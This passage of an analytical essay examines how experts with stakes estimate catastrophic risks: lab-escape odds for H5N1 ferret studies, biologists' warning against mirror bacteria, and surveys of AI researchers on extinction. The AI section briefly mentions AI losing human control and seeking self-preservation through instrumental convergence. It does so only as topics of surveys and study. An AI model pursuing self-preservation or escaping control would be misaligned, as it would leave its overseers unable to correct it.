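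One could make a compromise estimate by starting from the critics' 0.2%, dividing by 10 for Fouchier's equipment and by 8 for drugs and vaccines, and keeping the critics' range for worldwide spread. The risk would then be between 1 in 800,000 and 1 in 67,000 a year for each laboratory, far below the critics' range but still tens of thousands of times above Fouchier's number. Even the lowest risk and the lowest death toll would give about 20 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The factors of 10 and 8 are still guesses, but they do not depend on safeguards working when nobody knows there has been an accident.

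Fouchier also pointed out that laboratories had recorded no infections during a decade of similar transmission studies, though few laboratories did such work. Natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, and he argued that the next one is far more likely to arise naturally than to come from a laboratory. By the critics' figures, ten laboratories would add between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to a natural annual risk of about 3%. A natural pandemic would still be more likely, but at the upper end of that range the laboratories would increase the total risk by almost a third.

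### Whether the ferret virus would spread in people

Fouchier's disagreement with his critics over the smallest factor in his table was larger than that factor made it appear. He argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people and cause fewer deaths than the critics assumed. Virologists have often weakened human viruses by growing them in another species, as they did to make the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. He added that no ferret had died after catching the altered H5N1 through the air.

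None of the ferrets that caught the virus through the air died, but there were only six of them, and Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated that this result was compatible with a death rate of up to 46%. When researchers put the virus directly into the windpipes of six ferrets, all six died.

The critics also pointed out that the experiments had been justified by what they could reveal about people. If ferrets are a poor guide to people, the research is somewhat safer but much less useful. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a case in which only a quarter of such ferret viruses were dangerous to humans. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, which would still be very high, but health officials who used the results to decide which bird viruses to worry about would be wrong three times out of four. Fouchier had already argued that scientists learn a great deal from mice without assuming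 that every result applies to humans. This is a fair defence of basic research, but a weaker defence of the claim that the studies help officials predict pandemics.

Fouchier had also changed his description of the virus. In 2011 he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Michael Imperiale, a member of the advisory board, told *Science* in 2012 that the board had understood from Fouchier's paper that the airborne infection was lethal, but that Fouchier was now saying otherwise. Lipsitch and Inglesby suspected that the later statements were meant to make the experiments seem less risky.

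His incentives had certainly changed. In 2011 a frightening virus made his discovery more important, but by 2015 it was a reason to keep his experiments on hold. He may also have become more careful once other scientists examined his claims. Peter Palese, another influenza expert, is a useful comparison because, whatever his interests, he did not adopt his doubts about H5N1 to defend the ferret studies. He belonged to a group that had doubted the virus was a major threat since before the experiments. In 2012 he and a colleague wrote that fear "needs to be put to rest with solid science", as Virology Blog's *h5n1 facts not fear* (2012) reports.

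### Ten laboratories for ten years

A risk that looks small for one laboratory grows when many do the same work for years. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, assumed that ten laboratories would run such experiments for ten years. With a 0.2% chance of an escape per laboratory-year, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

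They estimated a 1% to 30% chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic. For a worst case, they raised the yearly chance of escape to 2.4%, which made an escape 91% likely. They multiplied that 91% by 30% to get a 27% chance of a pandemic.

On their own assumptions, the worst case should have been higher. At 2.4% a year, a hundred laboratory-years would produce more than two escapes on average, each with a 30% chance of starting a pandemic, so the chance of at least one pandemic is about 51%. But the 2.4% is a poor choice because it came from a government assessment of a planned laboratory in Kansas, which estimated a 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and infect livestock within 50 years. That estimate is weak evidence of how often a laboratory worker catches influenza and carries it home.

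The Kansas assessment is more useful as an example of an interested party revising its own estimate. The Department of Homeland Security, which planned the laboratory, later lowered its estimate from 70% to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee reviewed the new calculation and attributed the drop partly to "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". It also criticised how the department had treated events that depend on one another, a criticism Lipsitch and Inglesby later made of Fouchier. Klotz and Sylvester trusted the committee because it had no stake in the laboratory. But Klotz worked with an arms control organisation, which has its own reasons to emphasise danger.

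In a letter, Klotz (2015) showed that the risk depended heavily on what happened after a worker was infected. He accepted Fouchier's estimate that a worker would be infected less than once in a million years, but multiplied it by 30 laboratories and ten years, and assumed a 10% chance that the infection would spread and kill 140 million people. This gave 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 a year for each laboratory.

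Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, objected that only "just over a handful" of laboratories had done the work, all with rigorous precautions, and that Klotz gave no reason for the 10%. He called the death toll apocalyptic and out of line with past pandemics. He also conceded to his earlier critics that his tenfold credit for safety measures was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines did not exist for some of the bird viruses under study, and that safety equipment could not stop somebody from stealing a virus and releasing it. These concessions are more credible because they went against his interest, but he did not publish a revised total with them.

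### The Gryphon assessment

During the funding pause, the NIH commissioned the kind of detailed assessment that Lipsitch and Inglesby had wanted. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific completed it in 2016. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that Gryphon's work suggested a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that accidents in this research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. An escape of an ordinary influenza virus could kill 4 million to 80 million people.

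This estimate covers the whole country, so it is well below what Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would imply for several laboratories. But its lower end is still more than 60,000 times the risk that Fouchier's calculation implies for ten laboratories like his. Gryphon's client, the NIH, had funded the ferret studies, so any wish to please it would have pushed the estimate down. That makes it more significant that Gryphon's estimate was much closer to the critics' than to Fouchier's.

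Gryphon's figures have weaknesses too. The firm had little data on how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories, so it borrowed error rates from other industries. Its range also left out research abroad and deliberate misuse, which the firm considered about as serious as accidents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the range to account for misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the work takes place in the United States. This gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They also cite an estimate that a modified virus could kill up to a billion people, over ten times Gryphon's upper figure for an ordinary virus. Selgelid, whose analysis the NIH commissioned alongside Gryphon's, warned that no such calculation could determine policy by itself, because the public has to decide which risks are worth taking.

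### COVID-19 and the rules since

Virologists' interests became a subject of public debate during the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* that condemned "conspiracy theories" about an unnatural origin of the virus, and declared no competing interests. One of them, Peter Daszak, led EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for research on bat coronaviruses. Emails released under public records laws later showed that Daszak had drafted the statement. In June 2021 *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure from him.

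An outbreak traced to the Wuhan institute would have damaged Daszak's organisation, and readers of the statement in 2020 could not take that into account. They also had reason to think that the 27 signers had each made their own judgement, when many of them had endorsed a text by Daszak, who had the most at stake. His connection to Wuhan also gave him relevant knowledge, and it does not make the statement false.

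The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, later surveyed a broader group of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts from 47 countries for *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024). On average, the experts gave a 77% chance that the pandemic began with a natural infection from an animal and a 21% chance that it began with a research accident. About a fifth considered an accident more likely.

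The survey's answers were similar across academic backgrounds. If virologists had been protecting their field, they would probably have given an accident a noticeably lower probability than experts with less at stake did. The similarity is some evidence that they weren't protecting it, though experts in other fields get much of their information on the subject from virologists' papers. Scientists with strong views may also have been more likely to respond. The survey measures expert opinion, which is weaker evidence about where the virus came from.

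American policy has changed several times since 2014, when the government paused funding for some of this research. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework for reviewing proposals to enhance dangerous microbes, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. In May 2024 it announced broader rules, due to take effect a year later. On May 5, 2025, just before they did, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace them within 120 days. The order suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was ready. It also ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries the government considers hostile or poorly regulated. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Because these measures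 work through federal money, the order also called for a plan to cover research without federal funding.

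## Biologists who turned against building mirror bacteria

The virologists who altered H5N1 defended their experiments against critics who mostly came from other fields. By contrast, in December 2024 several biologists who had worked towards making mirror bacteria asked that nobody ever make them. They expected that doing so would take at least another ten years.

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, a property called chirality. Life mostly uses only one form of each. As WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains, the amino acids in proteins are almost all left-handed, while sugars are right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Evolution can't produce such a cell, because it works in small steps and would have to flip every molecule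 at once.

Biologists worry about mirror bacteria because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. A receptor on an immune cell fits a molecule on an ordinary bacterium roughly as a glove fits a hand, and it might not fit the mirror version. The body might then be slow to detect an infection and bad at fighting it. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, for much the same reason.

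In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) describe a worst case in which a mirror bacterium spreads through many ecosystems and kills a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They say they cannot rule this out, but they give no probability. One of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said they did not have enough information for a definitive estimate, according to IFLScience.

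Mirror molecules that are not part of a living cell cannot reproduce. They are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the WHO does not consider them a focus of concern.

### From a funded project to a warning

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out the danger in 1992, after another team made the first mirror-image protein, but few biologists took it seriously. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a workshop in February 2019 where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for bold ideas that the US National Science Foundation could fund. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a pioneer of synthetic cells, recalls that everybody there thought the idea was cool, and that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease attended.

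The NSF later awarded $4 million for designing and building mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared the grant with Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs (Dillon, *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*). Funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology. Adamala told Zimmer (2024) that a mirror cell would have been "a second tree of life".

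The alarm came from outside this group. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. Esvelt had already called for restraint over one of his own inventions, a method of spreading genetic changes through wild populations.

In February 2022 he took his worries about mirror life to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not reassure him, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists Relman knew well and turned to next. By late 2023 a growing group was treating the danger as a hypothesis and inviting experts to refute it.

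Adamala joined the group and became convinced of the risk. She told Ornes that she didn't realise it in a single moment, and that she was embarrassed not to have raised it herself. Glass heard the argument in early 2024 from Relman and an Open Philanthropy staff member. At first he thought the risk couldn't be real, but he felt worse as they worked through the counterarguments.

*Science* published the group's paper in December 2024. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries and included experts in synthetic biology, immunology, plant disease, ecology, evolution and biosecurity. A 299-page technical report accompanied the paper. Myers writes in *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria* that the report had 24 authors. At least four of the 38 had worked towards mirror cells: Adamala, Glass, Devaraj and Isaacs. Most of the group had at first doubted the danger. The group now recommended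 that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary.

When she stopped, Adamala gave up a line of research that she had expected to flourish for decades. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass write that they rarely call for bans and had been excited about mirror life until they learned how deadly it might be. But she did not lose her career, since her main subject is synthetic cells in general. In July 2026 her university announced that her laboratory and a colleague's had made the first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle (University of Minnesota, *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle*, 2026).

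The *Science* paper recommended that most research on ordinary synthetic cells continue. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that some experts fear this research could also make a mirror cell easier to build. The recommendation may well be right, but Adamala and Glass, who helped make it, had an interest in it because it let most of their own work continue.

### Why they stopped so early

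One possible explanation is that mirror bacteria were still far from being built. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars. Nobody had to abandon a nearly finished experiment, as Berg's laboratory did in the 1970s. But that distance also made the danger easy to ignore. Relman says that twenty years ago the argument seemed almost purely theoretical, which helps explain why the 1992 warning had so little effect.

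Biologists also had little money or status invested in mirror bacteria. JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a statement from Glass's institute, calls interest in them "currently academic", and Adamala and Glass write that very few laboratories wanted to make them. The virologists of 2014, by contrast, could have lost whole research programmes. Glass thinks companies could change this. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he imagines a future drug company promising that its mirror life is safely contained.

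At the 2019 workshop, biologists saw enormous medical potential in mirror bacteria as living factories for mirror drugs. By 2024 several of the same people thought the benefits were limited, because chemists could make the drugs in other ways. Chemical methods had improved in those years, which was a good reason for them to change their minds. But people who have decided to give something up also have a motive to believe it was not worth much, so their low estimate of the benefits deserves some scrutiny.

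The timing better supports a third explanation, that the biologists learned something from other fields. Between 2019 and 2024, Adamala's and Glass's professional interests stayed much the same, but they learned more about immunology and ecology. If their interests had determined their judgement, they should have kept thinking that mirror cells were safe. Specialists in gut bacteria also changed molecular biologists' minds at Falmouth in 1977, though in that case by reassuring them.

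Consulting an immunologist might not have been enough to reveal the risk. When Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, first heard about mirror life in 2024, he wasn't worried. Mammals can make antibodies against any shape, so he didn't see why a mirrored one would matter. Then he looked at the earlier stages of an immune response. The cells that detect and seize an invader rely on molecules of a particular handedness, so the body might never make antibodies.

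Paying somebody to look for the danger probably also helped. Before Open Philanthropy funded Esvelt, investigating the risk had been nobody's job, and the 1992 warning had not led anyone to do it. The arrangement resembles the "red team" that Calogero wanted for colliders. It has its own bias, because a foundation that exists partly to reduce catastrophic risks has reason to find them. Coefficient Giving now helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that some of the scientists co-founded to study the problem. The Venter Institute states that neither it nor the staff involved received funding for the research behind the scientists' warning.

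The 38 signatures also overstate how much people who studied the argument agree with it, because anyone who still doubted it would have had no reason to sign.

### What the critics dispute

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, also doubts that anyone will make them soon, and isn't sure they would be a threat. He puts them at "about position 382" on his list of likely harms to humanity. But he thinks too much is unknown for a proper risk assessment, and wants the research and discussion to continue.

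Adamala and colleagues also believe that mirror bacteria are at least a decade away, so the objection about timing does little to weaken their warning. A more direct objection is that immune systems might detect mirror bacteria more easily than they fear. Glycans, the sugar chains that help immune systems tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, occur naturally in both left- and right-handed forms, even on microbes that cause disease, and immune systems can recognise both. Another objection is that mirror bacteria would find less food they could use. Adamala and colleagues accept this but argue that freedom from predators could make up for it.

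Biologists cannot settle the question by testing a mirror bacterium, because they would first have to make one. They also have no natural evidence comparable to the cosmic-ray collisions that collider physicists could use. They can still test parts of the argument safely. For example, they can test the mirror version of an antibiotic on ordinary bacteria, which should respond exactly as mirror bacteria would to the ordinary antibiotic.

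*Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* reports tests of this kind, in which the mirror antibiotics did not work. Its reviewers found the evidence for its core observations solid but thought its conclusions went well beyond them. Evidence about immunity is thinner. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland (2026, *Danger in the mirror*) that scientists should next check whether immune systems really would miss mirror bacteria, which he thinks would not be hard with a laboratory and some money.

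Uncertainty about the risk matters less when a restriction would prevent little of value, so someone can find the warning exaggerated and still oppose building a mirror bacterium. Suppose, as an invented example, that the bacterium would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping and killing a billion people. Making it would then cause 100,000 expected deaths. A sceptic who puts the chance a hundred times lower would still expect 1,000 deaths, and chemists can make most of the same drugs without the bacterium.

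The critics' doubts matter more when a rule would stop useful work. The main dispute is over mirror versions of ribosomes, the structures that make proteins in cells. Adamala and others oppose building them because they think the remaining steps to a living mirror organism would be fairly easy. Zhu argues that mirror ribosomes could produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry does, and sees a large gap between a ribosome and a living thing. Fady would rather nobody made them, but could accept their use outside cells if nobody ever put them into a cell.

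Zhu's laboratory makes mirror molecules, so he would lose more than most from a strict rule and is well placed to know its drawbacks. He proposes broad guidelines that cover the health risks of all unnatural molecules and organisms, including mirror ones. Adamala and colleagues oppose new limits on most mirror-molecule research but want controls on some of the components that would make it feasible to build a mirror bacterium. Ireland reports that people in medicine and biotechnology still worry that rules will stifle innovation.

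### What funders and international bodies have done

At the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, participants signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have since ruled out paying for such work, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, which announced its decision in November 2025. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, took a smaller step in October 2025, when it added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

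International bodies have mostly issued advice. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. The WHO published an account of the subject in February 2026, and the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published a brief the following month. The brief, *Mirror Life*, warns of a possible "catastrophic threat to humanity" and calls for international agreement on red lines.

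These documents are not all independent evidence of danger. The WHO's account relies heavily on the *Science* paper and quotes its central recommendation. Matthew Nicotra, who had signed the 2024 warning, was one of five people who wrote *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published in November by RAND, an American research organisation. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has convened an international group to recommend policy. Its *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists five of the *Science* paper's authors as members and a sixth as a co-chair, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund provides the group's secretariat. The most useful check came from Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety, which independently examined the *Science* paper's analysis in 2025 and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

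So far the restraint is largely voluntary. The scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, but in February 2026 Ireland found no sign of a moratorium on work aimed directly at creating them. Fady was disappointed because he considers a moratorium a simple request. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe said scientists and officials often begin by thinking self-regulation may be enough. When her colleagues took them through scenarios such as a state seeking a new weapon, many decided that the existing rules would not be enough.

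## Surveys of AI researchers: who answers and what they say

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria volunteered their opinions, but finding out what a whole field believes also requires asking those who haven't spoken up. Several teams have surveyed AI researchers, and their best-known results seem to conflict. In one survey, half of the researchers gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. In another, about 3% named that danger when asked what worried them most about AI.

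### Where the 5% comes from

The 5% figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it emailed everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal) in 2022. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that about 18,500 of their 20,000 email addresses worked and that 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

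In its survey invitation, AI Impacts gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to keep people's feelings about the dangers of AI from affecting whether they took part. It paid participants $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. Before that, it had offered the money to one small random group and nothing to another, and the group offered money replied much more often.

Everyone answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants were told to assume that such machines would one day exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each person then received one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction, which also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in which people survive but lose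 control of their future.

| What people estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI causes either within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Either happens because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

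The median in the last row, 10%, is twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians, so the difference probably isn't due to chance. Mentioning a loss of control may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Participants were also inconsistent about timing. As a group, they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give them a 50% chance of being able to do every job until 2116. These inconsistencies are a reason to treat 5% and 10% as roughly the same answer.

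The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the October 2025 journal version of their paper that another team asked AI researchers a similar question in 2019 and got a median of 2%, with 524 of the 2,652 people contacted replying. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024. It has described the results as "coming soon" but does not appear to have published them, so its latest figures are three years old.

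### The people who did not answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in 2023 and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". (An existential risk is a threat of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) If many other sceptics also declined, the published estimates are too high.

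Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing such a disaster. If we take 40% as the share, and 15% of the people invited replied, then these worried respondents make up 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% of everyone invited. The views of the other 85% are unknown. If none of them is worried, the true share is 6%, and if all of them are, it is 6% + 85% = 91%. Narrowing that range requires some assumption about who replies.

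Suppose, then, that worried people are three times as likely to reply as everyone else. If p is the true share of worried people, their share among the respondents is

3p / (3p + (1 − p)) = 0.40

which gives p ≈ 0.18. Out of 1,000 people invited, 182 would be worried, and 60 of them would reply. Of the 818 others, 90 would reply. That makes 150 respondents, 40% of them worried, although only 18% of the field is. If worried people were instead a third as likely to reply, the true share would be 67%.

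A much smaller bias could move the median. On the question everyone answered, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, the true median would be below 5%, though perhaps not by much.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to the charge of bias, starting with people who dropped out. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people shown an ordinary question answered it. The medians would still have been 5% even if everyone who left or skipped a question about extinction had been among the least worried.

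This does not cover Dietterich, who answered nothing. But Grace estimates that only about 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, which would have been about 490 people in 2023. If none of them was worried, including them would lower a 40% share of worried respondents to 34%. Refusals like Dietterich's can therefore explain only a small part of the result. A larger bias would have to come from the roughly 15,000 people who never looked at the questions, most of whom knew little about the survey beyond its vague invitation.

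Some of them may have recognised the survey anyway, because the invitation named its organisers and linked to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of publicity. Grace replies that in 2022 she tried different logos and affiliations, with no clear effect on response rates. The median was also the same in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts.

Her best evidence comes from people with little interest in the subject. The survey asked how much participants had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. About 620 chose "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. People who had hardly thought about the danger are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm, so the 5% figure did not come from campaigners.

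The results could still be biased in another way, since people who had dismissed the whole subject may have ignored the email. An estimate from someone who can't remember thinking about a question is also weak evidence about the answer, and many people may say 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Dietterich doubts that most participants "are performing a careful risk analysis".

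People who had thought a lot about the subject gave a somewhat higher median for extinction, 9%. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of this group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about the subject. The 71% must be a mistake, because Grace and colleagues report that the same group's median answer to that question was 5%, so at least half gave 5% or less.

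AI Impacts also looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average, women 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract more junior people, which the citation figure supports. But Grace and colleagues report that seniority made little difference to the risk estimates. As with the drillers, no public record shows who is worried, so this comparison can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply.

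A better test would be to pay some people much more than $50, which Grace mentions as a possible improvement. If the extra money attracted many people who would otherwise have ignored the survey, and their estimates matched those of the other respondents, there would be much less reason to suspect that the majority who didn't respond think differently.

Critics have also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for early work on the dangers of mirror life. Grace answers that money for this kind of survey has been easy to find, and that much of it went to participants to reduce bias. The funding gives outsiders a reason to check the work, and they can, because AI Impacts has published the questions and the anonymised answers. One participant, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted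 taking part, complaining of "baseless speculation about human extinction".

### What researchers name without prompting

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team invited 99,516 people who had recently posted papers on AI to an online archive, and offered no payment. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers into about fifty categories, and put some answers into two or three.

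Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%, or about 126 people. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, which concerns whether AI systems will do what people want. Even with the answers about disempowerment, highly advanced AI and safety in general, these concerns total at most 12%.

Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the responses, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That goes further than the data allow, because respondents could name only one worry and had to leave out any others. By Karanam's reasoning, 89% of AI researchers would not be concerned about malicious use, even though it was the most common answer.

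Both surveys could be accurate even if they had reached the same people. A researcher might think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and a 90% chance of filling the next election with fake videos. She could truthfully answer "5%" to AI Impacts and "fake videos" to UCL.

The two surveys also share some other topics, so we can see how much the form of the question matters. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven situations deserved.

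| Worry | Closed questions, AI Impacts | Open question, UCL |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% call for substantial or extreme concern | 8.8% name it |
| Inequality | 71% call for substantial or extreme concern | 3.8% name it |
| Extinction or similar | 38% to 51% give at least a 10% chance | 3.4% name it |

The closed question's figure is about 10 times the open question's for false information, about 19 times for inequality, and between 11 and 15 times for extinction. The comparison is rough, because calling for substantial concern is not the same as giving a 10% chance, but the ratio for extinction is not unusual. Researchers in London rarely named extinction for much the same reason that they rarely named inequality.

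Even the priorities were similar across the surveys. When AI Impacts' participants rated the eleven situations, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh for extreme concern, behind false information, authoritarian control and biased decisions. UCL's open question is a good way to learn what is on researchers' minds, but it can't show how likely they think any of it is. A closed question can, but it requires a number and raises a danger that some people might never have thought of. The form of that number also matters, since members of the public in a related study gave far lower estimates as odds than as percentages.

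Dietterich objected to another part of the wording, which told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Many researchers do not assume this. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with broad human-level abilities, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% vs. 1%). But only the first of AI Impacts' four questions included the assumption, and the medians for the other three were no lower.

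The two teams criticise each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that the UCL team did not report any attempt to measure non-response bias and had a response rate of only 4%. UCL gives the rate as 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey, while the 4% figure counts only the 4,260 responses the team analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. The name of their department, which studies science and society, may also have attracted researchers who already cared about social problems.

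### Estimates from people who chose to attend

The bias that critics suspect in AI Impacts' survey is easy to see in groups formed around the subject. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers was 25%, five times the figure for AI authors.

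A month later an audience at Harvard University gave a still higher estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who had come to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. Their median answer was already between 40% and 60% before the event, and it rose to between 60% and 80% afterwards. Nate Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the paper.

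Few of the people at Harvard were AI researchers. Eight of the 89 were academics of any kind, and about half worked outside universities. Their high estimates reflect who goes to such a talk, and everyone knew from the book's title what to expect. Those who already knew the arguments well did not start with higher estimates than newcomers, so expertise does not explain the 50% either.

Some of the differences between the three groups come from the wording. AI Impacts asked about "severe" disempowerment, with no time limit in its main question. The summit's organisers left out "severe", and some attendees counted futures they did not consider bad. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10%. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which removes the possibility of government intervention, and had them choose from ranges instead of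 filling in a blank. AI also advanced considerably between late 2023 and early 2026. Nobody has asked all three groups the same question at the same time, so no one can say how much of the rise from 5% to 50% is due to self-selection.

Self-selection does not prove that the summit's attendees are wrong, either. They may have gone into the field because they were worried, or become worried by studying the problem. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, has the same ambiguity about cause and effect. In the survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such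 ideas. Field concludes that better explanations would help, which assumes that learning the arguments makes people worry. It could equally be that people who are not worried see no reason to read the arguments.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem by choosing a panel and surveying it repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects predictions every few months from AI experts, members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The ninth round took place in May and June 2026.

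In that round, the panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Superforecasters have no particular stake in AI, so their higher figure suggests that the experts were not exaggerating, at least by the standards of skilled forecasters.

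The experts also estimated the risk of a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate of the chance of this happening by 2100 was 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. This suggests that two experts may disagree about the danger mainly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. The question differs from AI Impacts', since a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction, and people could lose control of their future without mass deaths.

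A panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave more alarming estimates when rating each kind of AI risk separately. In *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Either the risks overlap a great deal, or people give higher numbers when they consider dangers one at a time.

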